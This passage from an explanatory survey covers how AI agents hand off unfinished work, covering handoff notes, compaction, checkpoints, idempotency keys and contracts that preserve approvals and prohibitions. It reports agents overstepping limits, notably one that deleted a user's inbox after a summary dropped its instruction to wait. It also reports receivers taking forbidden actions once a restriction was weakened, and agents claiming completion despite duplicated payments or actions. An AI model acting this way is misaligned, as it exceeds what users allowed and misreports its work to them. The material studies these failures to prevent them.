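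The difference is partly statistical. Every run provides a measure of effort, but the solve rate changes only when the format changes the outcome, which was uncommon. At 158 of the 181 points, Qwen either solved the task both with and without the full trajectory or failed both times. It solved the task only with the full trajectory at 17 points and only without it at 6.

The other reason is that a coding agent can recover much of what it lacks by reading the code and running the tests, so a missing record usually slows it down rather than preventing it from solving the task. A record of someone else's unsuccessful attempt also doesn't make a hard problem easy. At the 110 points where the repair was incomplete, Qwen solved 26 tasks with only the files and 29 to 31 when it also had one of the records.

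Much of the improvement came from leaving finished work alone. Devstral's total was 17 tasks higher with a free summary than with the files only, and 13 of those came from handoffs where the repair was already complete. It preserved 60 of the 61 complete repairs with a summary, compared with 47 with the files only. Without an account of what the sender had done, it was apparently more likely to keep changing a program that already worked.

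### Why failed attempts matter most

A failed test leaves no trace in the source code, so the receiver can learn of it only from a record or by running the test again. The results fit this at the 31 handoff points where the sender had seen a test fail and edited the program in response. With only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events at these points, compared with 101 after a first edit, when the sender had learned little worth passing on. A record raised Qwen's solve rate by 10 to 13 percentage points after a failure, but by less than 3 after a first edit. It also roughly doubled Devstral's solve rate after a failure, from 19.4% to between 35.5% and 38.7%.

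These are small numbers. Qwen's 13-point gain amounts to four tasks, and Gemma solved two fewer tasks with a free summary than with the files alone. The explanation is more convincing than the statistics, and Mishra-Sharma's experience with the abandoned numerical method supports it.

The format that worked varied between individual repairs. In one repair to Sphinx, a program for producing documentation, Qwen succeeded only with the full trajectory. In another Sphinx repair, it succeeded only with the structured note, which identified the fault, the relevant test and the sender's doubts about its partial fix. In a repair to the testing tool pytest, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and Qwen failed with it but succeeded with either the summary or the trajectory. Each result came from a single run, so it may be partly due to chance. KC and Budathoki also found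 that some receivers trusted the sender's interpretation too much and continued with an unproductive approach.

### When the facts exist only in the record

HSC-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues that includes the order service described earlier, covers both information the receiver can recover, such as test results a coding agent can get by rerunning the tests, and information it can't, such as what a customer asked for an hour ago. The benchmark has 1,039 tasks. Li and colleagues tested six models as receivers: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-4.1 wrote all the notes.

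In 300 of the tasks, the receiver gets the first ten steps of a coding agent's investigation and has to name the lines of code that matter to the fault. The F1 score combines the share of named lines that are correct with the share of correct lines that the receiver named. In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, 41 of which were among the 55 correct ones, so its score was 2 × 41 ÷ (44 + 55), or 0.83.

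GPT-5.4 averaged 0.075 when it received the most recent part of the trajectory and 0.229 when it received a structured note of the same length. The other five receivers improved by similar amounts. The notes included 93% of the relevant file names that the sender had come across. The most recent part of the trajectory included only 13%, because senders had often found the right file early and moved on.

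The other 739 tasks are invented scenarios in which the receiver keeps track of a user's choices, handles an order or reports on unfinished coding. Each has between 8 and 17 yes-or-no requirements, and a receiver passes only if it meets all of them. Li and colleagues matched the recent transcript and the free summary to the length of the structured note, so that none had an advantage in size. They also tested GPT-5.4 with two other inputs, the full history and the target state (the correct description of how things now stand).

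| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Free summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Structured note | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Target state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The free summary did slightly worse than copying the end of the record. The structured note came within six points of the full history.

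GPT-5.4 failed 42% of the tasks when given the full history, but only 15% when told the current state. Most of its failures with the full history therefore came from failing to work out the current state, not from missing information. If a user has chosen a plan, changed the region and revised a total twice, the receiver has to combine all of those messages correctly. A good note should do that work in advance and state the current position instead of just retelling events.

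Wording may explain part of the gap, because many requirements compare the receiver's answer with an expected phrase, and the target state supplied that phrase.

### A fragile advantage

All six receivers had higher pass rates with the structured note than with the recent transcript, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Li and colleagues then also required the receiver to give the correct order status in the field for what the tool had returned. Under this stricter scoring, GPT-5.4 still did 6 points better with the structured note, but the other five did 4 to 10 points worse with it.

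Of those five losses, only Qwen's was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the result does not show that structured notes are worse, only that a single requirement can reverse the comparison. The transcript may have done better because a recent transcript often includes the tool's exact output, while a note may paraphrase it. If so, the remedy is to copy exact values into the note, as KC and Budathoki's software did with test results.

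Li and colleagues also found receivers that repeated an action the note recorded as complete. They looked at 19 order tasks in which both the structured note and the recent transcript clearly recorded that the address had already been changed, and to what. In 114 runs with the structured note, two receivers, DeepSeek and Qwen, changed the address again, both on the same task. No receiver did so with the transcript. Qwen also never sent the report, which was the only step left.

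Repeats were rare across the order tasks, occurring in 18 of 2,316 runs with the structured note and 12 with the transcript. The notes seem to have improved receivers' reports more than their actions. The share of runs that correctly listed the completed actions rose from 77% to 87%, while the share that changed the address only once stayed at about 95%. Setting the same address twice does no harm, but repeating a payment would.

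### Why the studies disagree

KC and Budathoki found almost no difference between free summaries and structured notes. But GPT-5.4 passed 9 percentage points more of Li and colleagues' tasks with a structured note than with a free summary, partly because of how Li and colleagues prepared the summaries. They cut off 284 of the 739 summaries at a length limit. For the coding reports, they also told only the writer of the structured note which fields the receiver would have to fill in.

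Without the coding reports, the structured note led by 5.8 points in the average share of requirements met, and by 3.0 points on the 429 of those tasks whose summary was not cut off. Truncation and the extra information therefore explain much of the difference, but apparently not all of it.

The rest probably reflects what the receivers had to do in each experiment. KC and Budathoki's receivers could look up in the code whatever a summary left out, and they succeeded if the program passed its tests. Li and colleagues' receivers often had no other source for a user's earlier choices and had to report them in named fields, much like those in a structured note. A fixed format probably matters most when the receiver cannot check the facts itself.

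The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether a full history helps the receiver. All three receivers in KC and Budathoki's study had their highest solve rates with the full trajectory, and all six in Li and colleagues' study had their highest average scores with the full history. But Ganz and colleagues found that a weaker model's history burdened a stronger receiver, while a stronger model's history helped a weaker one.

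The relative strength of the two models explains much of this. KC and Budathoki's sender and receivers were of similar size, and the full trajectory most helped Devstral, which had done worst with only the files. Opus could solve most of its tasks alone, so Haiku's reasoning could add little and could mislead it. The instruction to treat the record as history is unlikely to be the main reason, since telling Opus about the change of model raised its pass rate by only about one point.

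HSC-Bench also differs in that its histories contain users' choices and completed actions, which even the most capable receiver could not deduce. This suggests separating the facts in a record from the sender's reasoning. Test results, users' decisions and completed actions are worth passing to any receiver, while a sender's theories are less useful to a more capable one. None of the three studies tested this directly, for example by giving Opus only the test results from Haiku's run.

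### Notes from an agent to its later self

An agent that compacts its own record, replacing it with a summary, is handing the task to itself. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slipstream* that this handoff is usually irreversible. The summary shapes every later step, so the agent's behavior stays consistent even when the summary is wrong, and nothing signals the error.

In one example, an agent was looking for a first name that fitted several clues. It had partly confirmed Tom and had not yet checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as candidates, and the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer. In another, an agent had removed calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. In a third, the agent had already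 identified a performer, but the summary gave a different name.

Omissions like the first example accounted for about 90% of the failures. They are hard to catch by comparing a summary with the original, because every summary omits most of the record, and it becomes clear which omissions matter only when the agent later needs the missing information.

Chen and colleagues let the agent keep working from the original record while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps on average. A model acting as judge then checks whether the summary preserves the plan and the facts behind those steps, and has it repaired if it does not. Checking only these few steps is useful because errors show up quickly. In web research, 97% of errors first affected the agent's behaviour at the next step. In coding, 60% did so at the next step and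 88% within three.

This raised accuracy in all 12 settings tested, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The gain came from the check, since letting the agent continue without the judge brought little or no improvement in the settings where that was tested. The models were fairly small, and the coding agents had to compact their records at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so stronger models with more room for their records may gain less.

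*ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improves the instructions for summarizing an agent's history. It collects tasks that the agent completes with its full history but fails with a summary. A language model compares the two records, identifies what the summary lost and rewrites the instructions. A second round examines successful runs for information the agent never used, so that later summaries can leave it out.

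They tested this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as making payments and managing playlists. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) later used the same 168 test tasks with a newer model, and included both ACON's instructions and their own method, TRACE. The two studies used different general instructions, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

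| History available to the agent | GPT-4.1 (Kang and colleagues) | MiniMax-M3 (Min and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 56.0% | 85.7% |
| Most recent steps only | 45.8% | 63.7% |
| Summary, general instructions | 43.5% | 71.4% |
| Summary, ACON's instructions | 56.5% | 62.2% |
| Summary, TRACE's instructions | not tested | 77.1% |

With GPT-4.1, ACON's instructions recovered everything that a general summary had lost, while the longest text the model had to read at once shrank by about a quarter. But with MiniMax-M3, they did worse than general instructions. Instructions based on one model's failures may not suit another, although TRACE's instructions, which Min and colleagues developed with MiniMax-M3, carried over well to Kimi K2.7 Code. It solved 84.5% of the tasks with them, compared with 82.7% with its full record.

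An agent in AppWorld can look up most information again, so lost facts cannot fully explain the damage from summaries. To isolate the effect of summarizing, Min and colleagues restored the situation at 590 points where an agent had summarized its record, and let it continue both with the summary and with the recent steps in their original form. With the summary, the agent's first action ran into an error about 11 percentage points more often, and the agent repeated more of its earlier actions over the next few steps.

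Agents with summaries also had trouble recognising that they had finished. At the tightest length limit, they stopped at the right point in 45% of samples, compared with 67% for agents with the full history. Min and colleagues conclude that summarising weakens the influence of recent events, which should determine the next action. TRACE therefore favours summaries that lead to fewer errors and repetitions in the steps that follow.

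Compaction also made results less dependable. With its full record, MiniMax-M3 succeeded on both attempts at 77% of the tasks, compared with 67% with TRACE's summaries and 60% with general summaries. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a summary was adequate.

### Progress files and fresh starts

An agent can also keep its notes in files, which survive compaction and the end of a session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) recommends this for work that takes hours or days. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's design uses one agent to set up the environment and another to write the code. The set-up agent turns a brief request, such as one for a copy of the messaging service Slack, into lasting files that include a list of features, according to notes on a 2026 conference talk, published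 by AI Engineer. This list records the work to be done before any of it begins, so later sessions do not have to reconstruct it from a summary.

With files like these, the context window can be cleared completely and a fresh agent started from a structured note, which Anthropic calls a context reset. Anthropic found this necessary for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work prematurely as it neared its context limit. Compaction left the problem in place because the agent was still continuing the same long conversation. A reset fixed it, but only if the note contained enough information for the new agent to continue the work.

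That finding may not last. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) uses these resets as an example of how assumptions built into a harness can become outdated as models improve, after a trial of the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5. These are a company's accounts of its own engineering, not controlled comparisons.

Whatever the model, a written note also lets a person read the assumptions being carried forward and correct them before the next session begins. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) stopped relying on Claude Code's built-in compaction because it was hard to see what information and assumptions the summary had kept.

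## Finishing the remaining work without repeating what is done

A receiver that misunderstands a half-finished program can usually recover by reading the files or running the tests again. Mistakes with payments, emails and deletions are harder to fix because these actions change systems that the agent does not own. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that such actions often cannot literally be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back. Discarding the unfinished work and starting again is therefore unsafe once an agent has acted on the outside world, even though in Ganz and colleagues' coding experiments it often worked better than continuing.

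*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send its receipt. The first model picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment goes through. Another model takes over before anyone has sent the receipt.

The receiver may start the task again and pay the invoice twice, or it may see the payment, conclude that the task is finished, and never send the receipt. Telling it to be careful doesn't help much, because it may skip a step to avoid repeating one, or repeat a step to make sure the task gets finished. It also can't switch to a different invoice, because the user's confirmation settled that choice even before the payment, when only the conversation recorded it.

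### How often agents damage their own half-finished work

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines what happens when an error stops an agent's block of code partway through. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again, although some of its actions have already taken effect. The same model continues the work, but it faces the same problem as the receiver of a handed-off task.

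In 13,988 recorded runs on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 code blocks that appeared to have failed after at least one such action. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent's new code issued the same actions again. Some repeats do no harm, so the researchers replayed a sample of 200 cases and compared the apps' databases before the failure, just after it and at the end of the run.

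In 143 cases, the researchers could confirm that an action had taken effect and judge the outcome. The recovery did harm in 30 of them, an estimated 24.6% after weighting for how the cases were sampled (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect, four deleted something unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the damage was still there at the end of the run.

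Nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping app, and a few models produced most of them, so the exact rate may not apply to other agents. Some of the wrong orders may also be planning mistakes that the agent would have made without any interruption.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

A request to an outside service can also time out, leaving the agent unsure whether the service acted on it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email.

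How often the strongest models duplicated an action depended on what had gone wrong. When the service had acted and only its acknowledgement was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked the service's records before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%.

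Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose that in one case the request is lost, and in another it will arrive after the agent has stopped waiting. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that wants to finish the task in the first case must eventually resend the request, so it will also resend it in the second, and the action will happen twice. Waiting helps only if the service has a known maximum delay, and few services document one.

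A handoff can easily fall at such a moment, so a handoff note needs a way to mark actions as done, not done or uncertain. The sender may also not realise anything is wrong. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported it had completed the task.

### Checkpoints, logs, keys and sagas

Engineers met these problems in databases and payment systems long before language models, and they developed several tools that agents now borrow.

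A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which the program can resume. It avoids the need to redo earlier work, but restoring it resets only the program. If a program pays an invoice and a developer then restores an earlier checkpoint, the invoice is still paid but the program has no record of the payment. Amazon Web Services' guidance on agents, *Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, tells developers to make every step safe to repeat before they add checkpoints.

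An action log records each action and its result, so a receiver can see, for example, that a payment went through. But a program can stop after the service has acted and before writing the entry, which leaves the log incomplete. The log also can't prevent a duplicate by itself. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a local record does not enable an outside service to recognise a repeated request. Searching the log for repeated calls misses other kinds of damage, such as a wrong deletion, which may be the first call of its kind. In their sample, Trofimov and Novikov found 75% of the repeated effects this way but only 41% of all the harmful recoveries.

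An idempotency key lets a service recognise a repeated request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes one version, in which the customer's program attaches a unique key to a payment request. Stripe stores the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that result instead of charging again. If the key is the same but the details differ, it returns an error. In Li's experiment, accepting keys on every action reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

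The key therefore has to be part of the handoff. A receiver that knows about an uncertain payment but not its key will create a new key if it retries, and the service will treat the request as a new payment. The receiver may also have limited time to use the key. In the first version of Stripe's API, keys can be removed once they are at least 24 hours old, and a retry with a removed key counts as a new request.

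Keys may not prevent harm if the model is left to assign them. Trofimov and Novikov had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, continue 17 interrupted runs. Six recoveries did harm without keys, five did when software enforced the keys, and seven did when the software also rejected every action without a key. The model kept giving the same operation a new key. Li's results probably differed because Li's agents were retrying a single request, while these agents were rewriting a block of code and had to recognise an old operation in a new form. A receiver in a handoff has to do the same with someone else's operations.

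Software could instead derive the key from the content of the request, so that identical requests share a key. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this method would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have blocked necessary actions in 30 runs, for example when an agent emptied a shopping cart and then needed to add the same product again.

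*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to handle work that cannot be finished, which is to split a long database transaction into a sequence of short ones. The system guarantees that either all of them succeed or compensating transactions make up for those that already ran. For the invoice, this would mean a refund if the agent could not send the receipt.

Compensation is a new action, so it can also fail, and it may not reverse every consequence of the original. Someone also has to choose the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving this choice to a language model, which may invent the wrong action. A refund is rarely what the user wants here, because the payment was correct and only the receipt is missing.

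*Cordon* (2026) tries to avoid the half-finished state by holding outside actions back until the system has checked the whole task. This works for an email that can wait, but it is awkward for the invoice because the receipt presumably does not exist until the payment goes through.

### How agent frameworks pause and resume

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model and its tools. The main frameworks can all save an interrupted run, but they differ in what they save and where they resume.

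LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, divides a program into pieces of code called nodes. When a run pauses for a person's approval, LangGraph saves its state and can wait indefinitely. When the run resumes, LangGraph reruns the whole paused node from the beginning. A node that emails a customer and then asks a manager to approve a refund would therefore email the customer again after the manager replies. LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside effects, such as sending email, after the pause or in a separate node. It also advises them to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, since these may have changed.

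Developers can wrap each outside action in its own task so that LangGraph reuses its saved result. A task that started but did not finish will still run again, according to LangChain's *Durable execution*. If someone deliberately returns to an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph also repeats all requests to outside services made after that checkpoint, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*.

Google's Agent Development Kit resumes a stopped task using a log of completed events. If tools A and B succeeded and tool C failed, it restores the results of A and B and runs C again. Google's *Resume stopped agents* warns that a tool may run more than once and tells developers to add their own check for duplicates to tools that make purchases. LlamaIndex's framework likewise restarts any step that was underway when the developer saved the state.

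These warnings all arise because a framework that finds an action started but not recorded as finished must either run it again and risk a duplicate or skip it and risk an omission. These frameworks run it again and leave the developer to deal with any duplicates.

Microsoft's Agent Framework saves checkpoints between groups of steps. Each checkpoint includes pending messages and requests, and a new copy of the program can load it and continue, so a run can move to another machine, according to Microsoft. In OpenAI's framework, a run that needs approval returns the tool calls awaiting a decision and a snapshot that the developer can store until someone decides, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*. Developers should resume from that snapshot rather than treat the approval as a new message, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*.

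According to Anthropic, a saved session in its Agent SDK contains every prompt, tool call and result, but not the files themselves. A separate feature can restore files that the agent changed with its editing tools, though generally not those it changed with shell commands. Restoring files does not change the conversation, so the agent's record then describes edits that no longer exist. Anthropic says that when work moves to another machine, giving a new session the results it needs is often more robust than moving the transcript.

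All these features restore a position in a program. When a developer has written the steps in advance, that position also determines what remains to be done. An agent that chooses its own steps has no predetermined list, so restoring its state prevents some repetition but does not show the receiver what remains to be done, such as sending a receipt it still owes someone.

### Fixing what is owed before the receiver proposes anything

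Deng and colleagues designed a method to supply that list, called Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion (CFRC). A commitment frontier is any point at which some choices or actions are already fixed and some of the request is still open. From that point, an acceptable continuation σ must meet three conditions:

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

The plan for the remaining work must be executable from the current state *s*, preserve the fixed progress *F* (the choices the user has accepted and the actions that have taken effect), and complete every open obligation in *O*. Paying again breaks the second condition, and reporting success without sending the receipt breaks the third.

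CFRC first writes a contract, before the receiver proposes anything. The contract draws on the original request, the trajectory, the current state, the receipts that tools returned, and the public descriptions of those tools. For the invoice, it records that the user confirmed INV-42, that the payment succeeded, that the receipt is `txn7.pdf`, and who should get it. It lists delivery of that file as the open obligation. It permits sending the file and checking its delivery, and forbids another payment.

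Ordinary software extracts the fixed progress from the tools' receipts. It also works out the open obligations in three of the five test environments, and a language model works them out in the two based on customer conversations. CFRC then freezes the contract, so an obligation stays in place even if the receiver omits it. The handoff notes in the previous section lacked this protection, and a receiver could misread or ignore them, as when two receivers in HSC-Bench repeated an address change.

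Next, the receiver has to plan the rest of the task before it changes anything. If the environment can be copied, it works on the copy. It can send `txn7.pdf` there, get back a message identifier, and use that to write the step that checks delivery, without sending a real email. The real message will have a different identifier, so the plan stores a reference to where the identifier will come from instead of the value itself. The finished plan is a graph of linked steps that send the file, check that it arrived, and tell the user.

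CFRC compares this plan with the contract. Each step must use a permitted tool and verified information, and no step may undo or repeat fixed progress. The plan as a whole must cover every obligation in the contract and include a source of evidence for everything the user will be told. If the plan fails any of these checks, CFRC rejects it without repairing it, and the receiver can submit another.

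Only an approved plan runs in the real environment. After each step, CFRC checks the receipt from that environment, and it accepts the task as complete only when these receipts show that every obligation has been met. A successful send on the copy does not count as evidence. If a step fails after something has changed in the real environment, CFRC stops, and another attempt needs a new contract based on the new state. CFRC does not undo earlier changes, so a failed run may still have sent the email.

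### Why checking each action misses an omission

Many safety tools check an agent's actions one at a time, just before they run. Such a tool would stop a second payment, but it would miss a skipped step. Suppose the receiver checks the payment's status and then tells the user that everything is done, without sending the receipt. The tool allows both actions, and it never checks the sending of the receipt because the receiver never proposes it.

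Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a check at the end of the task could reveal that nobody had sent the receipt. That might be soon enough for a receipt, but it would be too late for an agent that cancels a customer's old flight and then cannot book the new one. An agent that acts step by step can show only the part of its plan it has reached, so nobody can tell at that stage what it will leave out.

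### Results on five benchmarks

Deng and colleagues tested CFRC on five benchmarks in which agents change records in simulated systems. The main experiment used GPT-5.4-mini as the sender and the stronger GPT-5.5 as the receiver.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.5 alone | CFRC | CFRC's cost relative to GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATE-Bench (office workflows) | 52.7% | 61.3% | 63.3% | 36% |
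| τ²-Retail (shop customer service) | 65.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 22% |
| τ²-Airline (airline customer service) | 64.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 38% |
| ToolSandbox (conversational tool use) | 24.0% | 30.2% | 31.0% | 36% |
| Agent-Diff (business software) | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.8% | 41% |
| Average | 58.5% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 34.6% |

The 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 is small, and Deng and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The saving is much larger, and part of it comes from CFRC using the stronger model in only about 60% of tasks and keeping the weaker model's result in the others.

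The saving may be smaller in practice, because Deng and colleagues left out cache discounts, which favour a model that works alone.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, they started from the same handoff points and added one part at a time.

| How GPT-5.5 continued | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Took over directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the contract, acting step by step | 62.1% | $47.06 |
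| With the contract and a plan for the whole remainder | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With checks on the plan and on real receipts as well | 70.8% | $38.80 |

When the receiver took over directly, it scored hardly better than GPT-5.4-mini did when left to do the whole job. This fits the finding that stronger coding models gain little from a weaker model's unfinished work, although the tasks are very different. Giving the receiver a correct list of what was fixed and what was owed raised scores by only about three points. Enforcing the list helped most, mainly on the two customer service benchmarks, where scores rose by 10.5 and 11.6 points. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose by about two points or less.

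The rejected plans suggest that omissions are a real problem for capable models. In the sample that Deng and colleagues examined, CFRC rejected 43 plans, 25 of them because they did not cover an obligation. Only two of the 43 rejections were unnecessary.

Other pairs of models gave mostly similar results. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the sender and GPT-5.6 Sol as the receiver, CFRC scored 70.8%, compared with 70.0% for Sol alone, at 22.0% of the cost. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to Sol, the average was 5 points below Sol's, at 57.4% of the cost. CFRC preserves what the sender has done without checking whether it was a good idea, so a poor start limits what the receiver can achieve.

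### What happens when the contract misses something

Deng and colleagues prove that when CFRC reports success, the continuation has satisfied the contract, provided that the tool descriptions, checks and receipts are sound. Satisfying the contract means satisfying the user only if the contract lists everything the user's request still requires.

Suppose the user's request also implied an update to the company's accounts, but the contract lists only the receipt. The receiver plans to send the file and confirm its arrival. CFRC approves the plan because it covers every obligation in the contract. The file arrives, the evidence is genuine and CFRC reports success, but nobody has updated the accounts. Later checks can't detect the omission because they compare the work with the same incomplete list.

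Freezing the contract may even make this harder to correct. It stops the receiver from dropping an obligation, but also from adding one it has noticed. If the receiver included the update in its plan, CFRC would probably reject the plan for changing something outside the contract.

Deng and colleagues measured how often contracts were incomplete by comparing a sample with the changes each task required. The contracts recorded all 50 choices that users had confirmed, but only 62 of the 68 required changes (91%). The six missing changes were updates that the request implied without naming the thing to update. A later check happened to block four of these, and the other two ended in a false report of success.

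Those two come from 50 audited tasks, a rate of 4%, but with so few tasks the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The risk is probably greatest in conversation. Software that builds its list from tool descriptions can include the receipt a payment produces, but it will miss an agent's promise to explain something to a customer, because tool descriptions don't cover what the agent says.

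## Keeping approvals and prohibitions in force

If a handoff note omits a failed test, the receiver will probably run into the failure again, but if it omits a prohibition, the receiver notices nothing wrong and the work may even go faster. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, although the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to a post by Yue, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out the instruction.

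A restriction can also stay in the note but lose its force, as when the note about the vendor summary called the missing approval a formality. Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability (the information is still there) from operational preservation (it still limits what the receiver may do). Searching the note for "approval" would confirm only semantic availability.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem constraint drift. In one of its examples, a rule against deleting anything outside one folder turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.

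### Five ways to weaken a restriction

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations. In each trial, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified a restriction, such as a missing approval. A separate model call then wrote a handoff note, and another call, the receiver, chose an action from a list. The receiver was given the note and the task but not the underlying policy or the approval's status. The permissions never changed during a trial, so there was no reason to treat the restriction more lightly.

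The researchers tested five kinds of change to how the note was produced, most of them in more than one version. For each kind, the table shows the version that weakened the most restrictions.

| Change | What happens to the restriction | Notes that weakened it | Trials with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated compression | Successive summaries drop details, such as the fact that an approval for one ticket does not cover a copy of it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
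| Deferred ownership | The note leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Apparent consensus | Repeated assurances of low risk make the objection look settled | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Absorption into a plan | The restriction becomes a small adjustment to work that is going ahead anyway | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent | Approval in a similar earlier case stands in for approval now | 38.3% | 24.2% |

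When the note carried the restriction over unchanged, it always kept its force and no receiver chose a forbidden action.

Repeated compression damaged the most notes, but deferring ownership led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. This is probably because a compressed note mostly leaves things out, whereas a note that defers the approval gives the receiver an apparent reason to go ahead. Compression did much less harm when the summaries had to keep a fixed structure, weakening 27.8% of restrictions and leading to no forbidden actions. This is a good argument for giving restrictions their own place in a structured note.

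### The four fields of a restriction

Sun and colleagues break a restriction down into four fields:

- **Stop status:** do not send the summary.
- **Unmet condition:** the security review has not approved it.
- **Who can resolve it:** the security reviewers.
- **Permitted alternative:** ask them for approval.

They tested what each field contributes by adding some or all of the fields to 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and giving every note to two receivers.

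| Fields added to the note | Receiver recognised the restriction | Receiver chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the unmet condition | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except who can resolve it | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the permitted alternative | 91.4% | 0.0% |

These omissions were partial, because the original note might still contain a field that the researchers did not add. The repaired notes named the forbidden action even without the stop status.

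A companion test added one field at a time to freshly written notes, which shows each field's effect more clearly. With nothing added, receivers chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of trials. Adding only the unmet condition, that approval was missing, reduced the rate only slightly, to 73.4%. Adding only the name of whoever could resolve it reduced the rate to 21.9%, adding only the permitted alternative reduced it to 10.9%, and adding only the stop status reduced it to zero.

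The experiment's instructions partly explain this result. Sun and colleagues told receivers to treat the note as authoritative and to stop for an explicit block but not for a caveat. A more cautious receiver might have stopped when it learned that approval was missing.

The stop status alone succeeded in these trials, but no approval arrived during them, so receivers never had to work out whether a restriction had ended. The other fields are still needed in real work, because an agent that knows only that it must not send the summary cannot tell what would change that or whom to ask.

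### Checking permission before acting

Another remedy is to make the receiver check its permission before it acts, without changing the note. Sun and colleagues tried this on the same 64 notes. A mild instruction to check for visible authorisation reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter instruction, the result of a simulated permission lookup, and an instruction to request human approval each reduced it to zero. But 95.3% of the notes still misrepresented the restriction.

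A permission check therefore protects only the action being checked. If the receiver declines to send the summary but passes the same note to another agent that makes no check, that agent may send the summary. A test that recorded only the first receiver's action would miss this danger. Restoring the original restriction in the note protects everyone who reads it later, but someone has to know what the restriction was.

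Checking for permission in the system that records approvals is safer than relying only on the note, because a damaged note may describe the approval as a formality. For an action that nobody can undo, it makes sense both to keep the four fields in the note and to look up the permission immediately before acting.

### A test designed to produce failures

The percentages do not measure how often ordinary handoffs fail. Sun and colleagues wrote the office tasks, gave receivers a short list of possible actions, and designed the handoff conditions to make the restriction harder to keep in force. They also withheld the policy from the receivers, though many real agents could look it up. In the tests of repeated compression, a single model response simulated the whole series of handoffs.

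Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini weakened the restriction in 22.7% of its notes but never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, chose one in 58.3% of trials. Small tests in two real agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, produced the same kinds of failure. When ownership was deferred, receivers chose a forbidden action in six of eight trials in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph.

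The judgement that the restriction lost its force in the notes is better supported. Five other models assessed 240 notes without knowing how each was produced. By majority vote, they judged that the restriction had lost its force in 90% of the notes from the damaging or partly repaired conditions, compared with 2% of the notes meant to preserve it.

### What summaries leave out

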